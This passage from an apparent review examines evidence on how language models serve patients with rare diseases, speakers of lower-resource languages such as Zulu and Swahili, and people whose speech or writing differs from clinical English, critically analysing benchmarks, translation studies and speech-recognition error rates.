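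Lists of findings do less harm when they are short and relevant. Yang and colleagues gave Exomiser, an older program that compares a patient's findings with disease profiles, every finding that other software had extracted from the records. For patients with two to four textbook findings of their disease, Exomiser's five guesses included the right disease 13.4% of the time, compared with 36.9% when it was given only the textbook findings. Doctors could not prepare such a list in practice, because the researchers used the confirmed diagnosis to choose the findings. The result still helps explain the low scores on MIMIC-RD, where the few findings that mattered were among 128.

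Clean lists also explain why some studies find that older programs beat language models. In *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each case is a disease profile reduced to two to four slightly vague terms, and a system ranks a fixed set of diseases, typically 69. The score is the average of one divided by the right disease's rank, so always ranking it second would score 0.5. LIRICAL, an older program, scored 0.50, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.25. With tools, DeepSeek scored 0.72, but on a set of about six candidates, where a random order would score about 0.4.

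### The rarest diseases and the newest models

None of this settles whether models do worse on a disease because it is rare. Jiang and colleagues tested that directly, with the same kind of list for every patient and one guess that counted. They compared diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000 with rarer ones:

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
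| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Symptom-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The last row shows a simple program that scores each disease by its overlap with the patient's findings. It lost little accuracy on the ultra-rare diseases, so the lists of findings must often contain enough information to identify them, and the small language models failed to use that information. The program's 25.6% may be too high, because the patient records and the disease profiles partly come from the same publications. Under a stricter control for this, the program's accuracy fell to 5.2%, still level with the small models but well below DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure leaves out 90 ultra-rare cases, harder than average, for which it returned no usable answer.

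The small models' gap on ultra-rare diseases may exist because they were trained on too little text about them. The gap remained when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear equally often in text, but they had too few matched pairs to rule this explanation out. Averaging by disease instead of by patient narrows the gap considerably, to a factor of between two and six.

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5, the most recent of the leading commercial models in these comparisons, had the right first guess for 57.8% of patients at outside hospitals. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar 57.1% using only the text of a first visit, and 81.0% once test results were added. Many of the *RareLens* cases were published reports, which GPT-5 may have seen in training.

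Newer models are better at diagnosis in general. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test on general cases, GPT-5.4 got 80.2% of diagnoses right, GPT-6 Astra 87.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 90.7%. These models would probably also beat GPT-5 on rare diseases, but scores on general cases can't show whether they have closed the gap for the rarest ones.

### Patients still out of reach

A list of likely rare diseases is useful only if someone thinks to ask for it. In the *RareLens* study, 23 physicians read 371 rare cases mixed with 916 others, and without help they recognised only 36.9% of the rare ones as possibly rare. With the system's advice they recognised 56.9%, and the system alone flagged 78.4%.

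The team proposes running such a check on every patient at a first visit. On its main test set the screening model had a recall of 77.8% and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the other patients, and 82% of the patients it flagged did have a rare disease. But more than a quarter of the cases in that dataset were rare. If 1% of a clinic's patients had an unrecognised rare disease, the share of flagged patients who had one would be

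$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.778}{0.01 \times 0.778 + 0.99 \times 0.065} \approx 11\%.$$

Eight out of nine alarms would be false, and each could lead to tests and worry. The 82% figure does not reflect this, though that many false alarms may be acceptable for a disease that otherwise takes years to find.

Reliability marks can also exclude patients with thin records. Jiang and colleagues tried marking a diagnosis as reliable when the matching program scored its first choice well above its second. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings got the mark, compared with about a quarter of those with more than 15. Yet the program was right for 19.4% of patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. People at a first appointment, or in a clinic that records little detail, would get almost equally good suggestions, but none would be marked as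 reliable.

Nearly 2,000 rare diseases have no cases at all in RaDaR's training data, real or synthetic, because the databases do not list their symptoms. Training the smaller model on synthetic cases also improved its accuracy on diseases for which the team could not generate any, which suggests that some skill carries over, though accuracy remained lower for these diseases. Researchers identify some 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases every year, and the method cannot generate synthetic patients for a disease until doctors have described the first real ones.

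## Patients who use languages other than English

Swahili and Zulu have many millions of speakers, but researchers call them lower-resource languages because there is little digital text in either, and even less about medicine. A model can answer medical questions badly in these languages, or mistranslate what a doctor wrote in English. Researchers have tested question answering mostly with translated exam questions, and translation mostly with hospital discharge instructions.

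### The same thousand questions in nine languages

*HealMed*, released in August 2026, contains the same 1,000 items in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The items are 300 multiple-choice questions, 300 questions about how two medical statements are logically related, and 400 questions that need a written answer. Software translated the English items. Two medical experts fluent in both languages then compared every translation with the original and corrected it.

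The team tested 14 models on the 600 items with fixed answers. It compared each model's average accuracy in the six languages that have plenty of digital text to its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Accuracy in those three languages was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower for the five proprietary models, 13.6 to 20.8 points lower for the three medically specialised models, and more than 20 points lower for some general open models.

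Including Thai makes these losses look smaller. Compared with English, the 14 models lost an average of 5.9 points in Thai, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese, but 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The table shows ten of the models, with percentages averaged over the six fixed-answer datasets from the team's full results:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Points lost in Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
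| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | 87.4 | 82.3 | 77.6 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 78.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 29.9 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 76.9 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 51.3 |
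| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 65.6 | 30.3 | 51.4 |

The proprietary models did nearly as well in Swahili as in English, but not in Zulu. On 75 questions from medical licensing exams, Claude Opus 4.8 got 74 right in English and 59 in Zulu. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the 14 models, had a larger drop from English to Zulu than o4-mini, even though o4-mini came out more than a year earlier.

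Some of the lowest scores probably reflect trouble following instructions rather than a lack of medical knowledge. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B correctly answered one of 75 Spanish exam questions translated into Zulu, while random guessing among the five options would have yielded about 15 correct answers. The instruction to reply with a single letter was also in Zulu, so the model most likely failed to give a valid answer to many of the questions. Such a model would still be useless to a patient, but teaching it to follow instructions in Zulu may be easier than teaching it medicine.

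Yang and colleagues, who built the larger GlobMed benchmark, suggest three reasons for losses like these. Pretraining data contains little general text in these languages, and even less medical text. Models also process text in fragments called tokens, and software designed around other languages may split Zulu words into many small pieces that carry little meaning. The team did not test how much each reason contributes.

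### Written answers

Ten of the models also answered the 400 open questions. GPT-5.5 compared each answer with an expert-checked reference and scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including completeness and safety. The share of answers averaging below 3 was 10.3% in English, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu.

The two proprietary models in this part of the test did about as well in lower-resource languages as in higher-resource ones. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.35 in the lower-resource languages and 4.31 in the higher-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. All eight open models did worse in the lower-resource languages, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring 1.35 points lower.

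Language problems were more common than dangerous advice. In Zulu, 64.2% of answers had problems with medical terms, 52.7% had major problems with fluency, and 30.9% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Still, 22.5% of the Zulu answers had a safety score of 2 or lower.

The scoring is uncertain. *HealMed* compared GPT-5.5's scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but not in Swahili or Zulu. The average scores were almost identical in Thai, but GPT-5.5 scored Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than the experts did. If it also scored Swahili answers that much too low, this alone could explain most of the models' average loss of 0.94 points in Swahili.

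The open models' answers in Swahili and Zulu do seem to have been worse, although the exact size of the drop is doubtful. A judge that was harsh on everything in those languages would also have marked down GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but their scores held steady.

### When the translation changes the score

A bad translation can make a model look worse than it is, for instance by changing a question so that the official answer is no longer right. It can also make a model look better than it is, because a literal translation stays close to English, the language the model handles best. *HealMed* measured the effect by running the models on both the raw and the corrected translations.

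Correcting the translations raised some scores and lowered others. On the fixed-answer items, the average absolute change was 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any higher-resource language. On MedNLI, the test based on notes from Boston, corrections raised the models' average score in Swahili by 3.3 points. On the open questions, scores fell in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though by no more than 0.15 on the five-point scale. The team suspects that GPT-5.5 favoured wording close to the uncorrected translation.

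The Zulu figure is surprisingly large, since the experts changed only 1.1% of the words. Chance probably explains part of it. Each model answered each question once, on a setting that lets its answers vary. Suppose a model guesses among four options on 75 questions. Its score in two runs on identical text would differ on average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{75}} \approx 5.6 \text{ points.}$$

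Several open models scored close to chance in Zulu, so their scores could have changed this much even if no one had corrected the translation. The Thai result is better evidence that translation matters, because most models did well in Thai and the experts changed 9.1% of the words.

Some of the changes did not correct mistakes. A Thai clinician told the team that doctors use English for many technical terms because there is no authoritative Thai version. A translation that puts every term into Thai may therefore not match how Thai doctors write.

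Translation errors of this size cannot explain an average loss of 28.9 points in Zulu, but they could easily hide or create a difference of two or three points. Rankings of the best models by their language gaps are therefore unreliable.

### Training small models on translated questions

GlobMed, first released in January 2026, covers more models and languages, with less checking of the translations. Yang and colleagues tested 56 models on six of the same datasets in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They ran every test five times, which reduces the effect of chance. But experts reviewed only samples of the translations, and the medical dictionary that guided the translation software covered eight well-resourced languages and no African ones.

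Nearly every model did markedly worse in the four African languages. Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma 27B averaged 64.8% across all 12 languages, compared with 58.8% for the general model it came from, but several other medical models did worse than the general models they came from.

As a remedy, the team also trained four small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on GlobMed's questions in all 12 languages. For two of the models, it added worked reasoning from a larger model. Average accuracy rose by nearly 40% relative to the starting level. Qwen3-4B's accuracy, for example, rose from 43.8% to 62.2%.

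Percentage gains look most dramatic where the model started lowest, as Qwen3-4B's results on medical licensing questions show:

| Language | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.5 | 62.3 | −2.2 | −3% |
| Spanish | 56.0 | 59.1 | +3.1 | +6% |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 42.2 | +19.3 | +84% |
| Yoruba | 17.0 | 39.0 | +22.0 | +130% |
| Wolof | 10.0 | 43.8 | +33.8 | +339% |
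| Zulu | 9.7 | 42.2 | +32.5 | +336% |

In Zulu, the trained model still answered fewer than half the questions correctly and scored 20 points lower than in English. Before training, it had scored below chance, so some of the gain probably came from learning to give a valid answer. This effect was probably largest on a two-option test, where guessing would score about 50% and Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Wolof rose from 3.2% to 69.6%.

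However, training lowered the same model's score in Spanish from 69.7% to 56.4% on exam questions originally written in that language. The overall average does not show this loss, which would matter to a clinic that treats both Spanish and Zulu speakers.

Clinics cannot download these models because the training data included MedNLI, whose access rules prevent Yang and colleagues from releasing the trained weights. The code and the rest of the data are public, so another group could repeat the training without MedNLI. But the original training used 16 high-end graphics processors, more than most clinics have.

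### Instructions to take home

Translation errors matter most when a patient acts on the text. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and a Microsoft program each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators then graded 148 short sections without knowing who or what had produced each version, and paediatricians settled cases where the effect on care was unclear. These are the shares with at least one error that could affect care:

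| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Full instructions, machine | Full instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In one serious error, a warning to check that a feeding tube was in the right place became a warning about a test tube. In another, the changes in sensation that patients could expect after surgery became "changes in poetry". The professionals' error rates were also far from zero, so a fair test of a machine should compare it with humans.

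The Somali result is weak evidence about LLMs because the Microsoft program was an older type of software built only for translation, not an LLM. The hospital had also considered an LLM, but its language staff preferred the older program after a trial on two sets of instructions per language, and its technology leaders worried that an LLM would make things up.

Clinical tests of LLM translation are smaller and more encouraging. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), medical translators graded translations of four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each made them in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. But ChatGPT-4 produced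 only 12 translations, so the true share with such errors could plausibly be as high as about one in four. The tools also date from September 2024.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a pilot at one hospital, found Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations clinically acceptable. Reviewers flagged one case because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions, so a patient's country or dialect can matter even in a well-resourced language.

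The study with the widest range of languages is *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026). Four leading models from late 2025 translated 22 public leaflets on vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. Software, with no human graders, scored how close the returned text was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole averaged 0.952, and four well-resourced languages averaged 0.948, a difference that could be due to chance.

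They also tested two ways the scores might have been misleading. A model might translate its own odd phrasing back correctly, so they had other models do the return translation, and the scores barely changed. Tagalog versions kept 68% of the English medical terms, which might have made them look more faithful, but versions with more English terms did not score significantly higher.

The main weakness is the score, which, as Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge, can miss a wrong dose or a "take" that has become "do not take". When they compared the translations directly with professional ones, the two lower-resource languages scored significantly lower, at 0.837 against 0.879 on a different scale. Leaflets are also tidier than a busy doctor's typed instructions, which may contain abbreviations and mistakes.

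The results for Vietnamese show how hard it is to combine these studies. Vietnamese translations scored as well as Spanish ones in the leaflet study, and Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors in any tool's Vietnamese translations. In Seattle, the older program made errors that could affect care in 41% of Vietnamese sections. LLMs may have largely solved the problem, or four short texts and an automatic score may have been too weak a test to reveal it. Grading an LLM's translations of the Seattle instructions in the same way would help settle the question.

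US rules require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical medical documents. In an emergency, a hospital can use the translation first and have it checked as soon as practicable. Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that the rule may leave patients without a translation when translators are scarce, but say their data cannot justify relaxing it.

The usual alternative to a machine translation may be no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. A Spanish version with an occasional error is probably better than English instructions the family cannot read. The case for the Somali versions is much weaker, because nearly all of them contained an error that could affect care.

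### What translated questions leave out

Like the translated MedNLI items, the exam questions in *HealMed* are a weak test of whether a model knows local medicine. They came partly from Spain, the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and one set of patients' questions came from people who had written to the US National Library of Medicine. A nurse in rural South Africa, by contrast, may need to know how to treat tuberculosis in a patient with HIV using the drugs the clinic has in stock.

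The team checked whether answers suited the patient group, and fewer than 3% had a problem. But a model has few chances to give locally unsuitable advice when the questions were written for patients in other countries. None of the 23 medical experts listed a workplace in Africa. Four people at Vambo AI in Johannesburg co-wrote GlobMed, but its questions are also translations. Yang and colleagues say that regional disease patterns and social context matter as much as language, and they plan to work on them next.

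A test written by local clinicians would cover the right diseases and drugs and avoid translation errors, but scores from different places would no longer be comparable. If a model got 60% on a Kenyan test and 80% on a German one, the Kenyan questions might be harder. This limitation applies to BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text in nine languages, with which *HealMed* compares its approach. Local clinicians could get around it by writing questions in Swahili and having experts translate them into English. A model's score on the English version would show whether it knew the local medicine, and the difference between the two scores would show how much the language lowered its score.

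Exam questions are also very different from the notes written on a hospital ward. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025) used real Korean psychiatric notes and model-generated English translations of them. Three authors checked every translation for misreadings, omissions and additions, and judged whether any error could change the diagnosis. Repeating this in Swahili or Zulu would require access to a hospital's own records, because the 2024 review of public clinical datasets obtained none from Africa.

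### Models that a clinic can run

A patient with a phone may be able to use a leading commercial model, but a hospital that cannot send records outside its network needs a model it can run itself. Every such model tested in *HealMed* did badly in Zulu. The best of them scored 60.0% on the combined measure for Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while the weakest proprietary model scored 79.0%.

The models' age alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, less than two weeks before Qwen3-32B came out, but o4-mini scored 77.6% in Zulu and Qwen3-32B scored 30.3%. Open models also differ from each other. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy, but Gemma lost 9.7 points in the lower-resource languages and Qwen lost 26.8. A hospital that compared only their overall or English scores could easily pick the wrong model for its patients.

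*HealMed* also left out some of the stronger open models. In GlobMed's tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7% across the 12 languages, compared with 77.3% for the best proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the two were equally good in the eight well-resourced languages, gpt-oss-120B would have trailed by about 7.5 points on average in the four African ones, a much smaller gap than *HealMed* found between open and proprietary models.

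The smaller gpt-oss-20B averaged 67.4%. The best model that Yang and colleagues trained on translated questions, which had 8 billion parameters, scored 66.2%. Unlike that model, gpt-oss-20B is free to download. A clinic that can run it may gain more from choosing a good general model than from paying for its own multilingual training. A clinic with weaker computers has fewer options, and models that reason before answering also take longer to reply.

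The most recent open model in *HealMed* dates from May 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap further. A clinic would still need to test them in its patients' languages. Neither benchmark includes Somali, the language in which the Seattle hospital's translation program did worst.

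## Patients whose speech or writing differs from medical English

Most benchmarks present cases in doctors' English, with standard terms and the findings in a familiar order. Patients describe the same illnesses in everyday words and mix in their worries, and some have an accent or a speech disorder. A model could do worse for these patients than for other English speakers, even when both report the same facts.

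### One case in three voices

To test this, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 multiple-choice cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, in three versions each. One version kept a clinician's voice. In the "socioeconomic" version the patient worried about money and work, and in the "cultural" version the patient spoke of family and tradition and described symptoms in metaphors. The instructions prohibited demographic labels. Software checked that every fact in the original appeared in each retelling, and three physicians who read 300 of the 3,000 retellings found no facts missing or altered.

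Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% for the cultural voice. Every model did worse in both patient voices than in the clinical voice, with about 26% more wrong answers on average. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap was no smaller for them, though a sample of 12 models could easily miss a modest effect of size.

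One case shows how hard these errors are to explain. A 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude to customers, struggles to find words and can't manage his accounts. The right answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which typically affects behaviour and language early. The most common wrong answer was Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. In the clinical version the patient denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models treated the metaphor as a symptom.

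The socioeconomic version casts doubt on that explanation. In it, the man says "I ain't seeing things" and doesn't mention spirits, but 8 of 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia. That version also ended with the full original exam text, which plainly states that he had no hallucinations.

The clinical version may have been easier to diagnose. The original exam text says that the man was rude to customers and had trouble planning tasks, while the clinical version replaces these descriptions with "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", textbook signs of frontotemporal dementia. If many cases were reworded this way, some of the gap comes from this extra diagnostic help.

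### Other differences between the retellings

The patient voices also differed from the clinical voice in ways that had little to do with voice. They averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117. About half left out the patient's age in numbers, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues recalculated the gap on questions where these differences were smaller:

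| Questions included | Number | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| At most one relevant addition per retelling | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age given in numbers in both patient voices | 299 | 8.5 |
| Both of these conditions | 106 | 6.5 |
| Original text included in full (socioeconomic voice only) | 84 | 6.8 |

The gap was nearly the same for the shorter half of the retellings (9.4 points) and the longer half (9.8 points). Missing ages explained a little of it. On the 106 most closely matched questions, the gap was about a third smaller, but its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 10.5 points, so the true reduction is uncertain.

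One other difference between the clinical and patient retellings remained in every subset. The model that wrote them ran at a low randomness setting for the clinical voice and a much higher one for the patient voices, which made the patient wording less predictable. The clinical version was also in the third person, while the others were in the first. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings, and they suggest a plain retelling at the higher setting as a control.

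It is also unclear how closely the voices resemble real patients. No one from the communities in question judged them, and the physicians rated the cultural voice the least realistic. In it, the shopkeeper says that the names of common things hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket", and few patients talk like that. But real patients also leave out facts, which these narrators were not allowed to do.

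### Rewriting the account first

The team also tried several ways to narrow the gap. These are average percentages for the 11 models that could follow all the instructions, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
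| Both of these instructions | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into a fixed form | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Telling a model to ignore how the patient spoke reduced the accuracy gap between clinical and patient voices by 14%, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the clinical voice. In another approach, the model first rewrote the patient's account as a standard clinical case, then answered from that text without seeing the original. This halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points.

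Some of that improvement came from the wording of the question. After rewriting, the model also received the exam's own question sentence, which many of the patient narratives had paraphrased. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points where both narratives already contained that sentence and by 5.6 points elsewhere.

Step-by-step reasoning was as accurate as rewriting for the patient voices and 4.3 points more accurate for the clinical voice. A developer who looked only at the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient voices would choose rewriting, although it left no group of patients better off than step-by-step reasoning did. Combining the two methods might work better, but the team did not test that.

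The rewrites also contained invented details. Of the rewrites based on patient voices, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and this age was typically eight years off. A vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the account appeared in 29% of rewrites from the socioeconomic voice and 19% from the cultural voice, compared with 8% from the clinical voice. Gemma 3 12B invented details in 5% of its rewrites, and Ministral 8B did so in 39%.

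The rewrites also omitted facts. In a sample that another model checked, they kept 96% of the facts from the clinical voice but only 84% from the socioeconomic voice and 81% from the cultural voice. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing a number in the rewrite only if it appears in those words.

### Results from leading models

All 12 models in that experiment are small enough that a hospital could run them itself. The best evidence on the strongest commercial models is in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026). Xia took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and rewrote the patient's complaint and history in six styles, including very polite, anxious, poorly educated and dialectal. Xia prepared each version in Chinese and English and ran every model on each one three times.

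The style made little difference to accuracy. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 97.9% and 99.1% across the six styles, Claude Fable 5.2 between 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon between 96.7% and 97.8%. The English results were just as stable.

The test was easy, however. It covered 35 common conditions, and the models were given complete histories and the hospital department each patient had visited, which narrows down the diagnosis. With scores this close to 100%, a difference between easy and difficult wording would be hard to see.

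Results from two small models suggest that the light rewriting also mattered. Gemma 3 4B scored between 63.2% and 65.6% across the styles, and MedGemma 1.5 4B between 54.1% and 57.5%. Their scores varied little by style even though both had plenty of room to do worse, but Xia left them out of the main analysis because their answers varied so much between identical runs. In the three-voices experiment, an earlier MedGemma of the same size lost 13 points. Xia's text for poorly educated patients was about as long as the neutral version, whereas Singh and colleagues' patient voices were more than twice as long as the clinical one. Testing the leading models on those longer retellings would show whether they are really more robust.

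Xia also found that a common automatic measure can show a gap where none exists. The measure, which counted how many of a case's key medical terms appeared in the model's answer, fell by 6.9 points for poorly educated patients. But the models had often given the same information in the patient's own words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest" instead of the listed term "retrosternal crushing pain".

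There is much less evidence on real varieties of English. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in English influenced by Yoruba. Another model, NatLAS, fell from 85% in standard English to 55% in Pidgin. All these figures are multiples of five, which suggests a test of about 20 cases. At that size, a 15-point drop would be a difference of three cases.

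### When the model has to ask the questions

In a conversation, a model has to ask for facts that a written record would provide all at once, and what the patient mentions first can determine what the model asks next. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into simulated consultations to study this. One language model played the patient. The patient's education, fluency in English, mood and occupation varied, but the medical record for each case stayed the same. Fifteen models, including the one that played the patient, each played the doctor.

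Diagnostic accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for the least educated patients than for the most educated. Weaker English also lowered accuracy, while the patient's mood had less effect. In two consultations about the same case of heart failure, the less educated patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model gave a vague digestive diagnosis. The more educated patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which prompted a question about breathlessness when lying down, an important clue.

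The models did badly with all kinds of patients. The best, Kimi-K2.5, diagnosed 72.0% of cases from the complete record but 41.9% in conversation. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 63.5% to 24.7%. Newer models would probably do better, but their near-perfect scores on Xia's complete records don't measure how much a patient's education affects the models' performance in conversation.

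Human doctors might have the same problem, since they too may ask better questions when a patient mentions the right symptom. On 60 hard cases, three resident physicians averaged 48% and five models averaged 27%, but that comparison gives only an overall score for each doctor.

### Typos, dramatic wording and gender cues

Smaller changes in a message can also alter a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 cancer cases with questions from patients and 147 health questions posted on Reddit, leaving out conditions where gender matters medically. They changed each message in nine ways. Some changes added typos or extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience with computers. Others swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added hedges such as "maybe" or exclamations such as "wow".

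Four models answered each version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. From the answers, the researchers recorded whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive something such as a test or a referral. They ran the unchanged messages more than once to see how often the advice changed by chance, and subtracted that rate. These are the remaining effects on advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

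| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the team had reliable answers from clinicians, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. But that range matches the changes in either direction, and changes towards managing at home were less common.

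Even those smaller figures count only changes toward less care, so they do not show that altered messages led to less care on balance. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy did not change, so the altered messages must have corrected about as many errors as they caused. This is better evidence that the models were unstable than that they consistently gave worse advice to people who write a certain way. However, the corrections do not help patients who were wrongly told to stay at home.

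Under most of the changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against visiting a clinic. With extra spaces, they made about 7% more errors for women. The men and women in the dataset had different illnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Similar differences appeared when the researchers removed gender cues and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

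In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, mostly from exams, every change lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Putting the text in lower case reduced it about as much as swapping the patient's gender. The drops were so similar that something common to all the altered versions, rather than each particular change, may have caused them.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people react the same way by having 36 medical students answer the same three questions about 800 original and altered cases. They concluded that models were more sensitive than the students to changes in style and gender. But they measured consistency with mutual information, which measures how well one answer predicts another and depends on how varied the answers are. A model that advises every patient against managing at home therefore scores zero, even though its advice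 never changes.

The models almost never recommended managing at home, which limited how high they could score. Using natural logarithms, a reader who says yes to 1% of patients can score at most 0.056, while one who says yes to 40% can score up to 0.67, even if neither ever changes an answer. The models could therefore look less consistent than the students only because they were more cautious. It would be fairer to compare how often each changed their answers.

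### Errors in recognising speech

Software that works from a recording first has to recognise the words. The standard measure of its mistakes is *word error rate*:

$$\text{word error rate} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number the person actually said. Suppose a patient says, "Um, this cough makes my chest hurt all night long", and the software writes, "Coffee makes my just actually hurt all night long." It replaced two words ("cough" and "chest"), left out two ("um" and "this") and added one ("actually"). Five errors in ten words is an error rate of 50%. Losing "um" counts as much as turning "cough" into "coffee", so the rate does not measure how much medical information was lost.

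Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared the error rates for Black and White patients talking to nurses at home in New York. These are the medians:

| Speech recogniser | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 37% | 54% |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 72% | 75% |

The difference for Whisper could be due to chance. The study recruited 35 Black and White patients, but the error rates come from only ten of them, five in each group. One patient with a quiet voice could noticeably change a group's result. Some errors occurred because the software attributed the patient's words to the nurse, especially in short replies.

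The gap in medical content could be smaller than these rates suggest, or even be reversed, because error rates for names, including drug names such as Tylenol, were higher for White patients. That result is also weak, since the transcripts contained only 21 medical names.

Studies of general speech are consistent with the overall rates. Zolnoori and colleagues cite Koenecke and colleagues' finding that commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. They also cite Graham and Roll's finding that Whisper was more accurate with American and Canadian accents than with non-native accents, particularly those of people whose first language is tonal, such as Vietnamese.

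*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review, concludes that general recognisers need special adaptation to work reliably for people with speech disorders. Dysarthria is one such disorder, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred or slow. Strokes and Parkinson's disease can cause it, so many people with dysarthria see doctors often.

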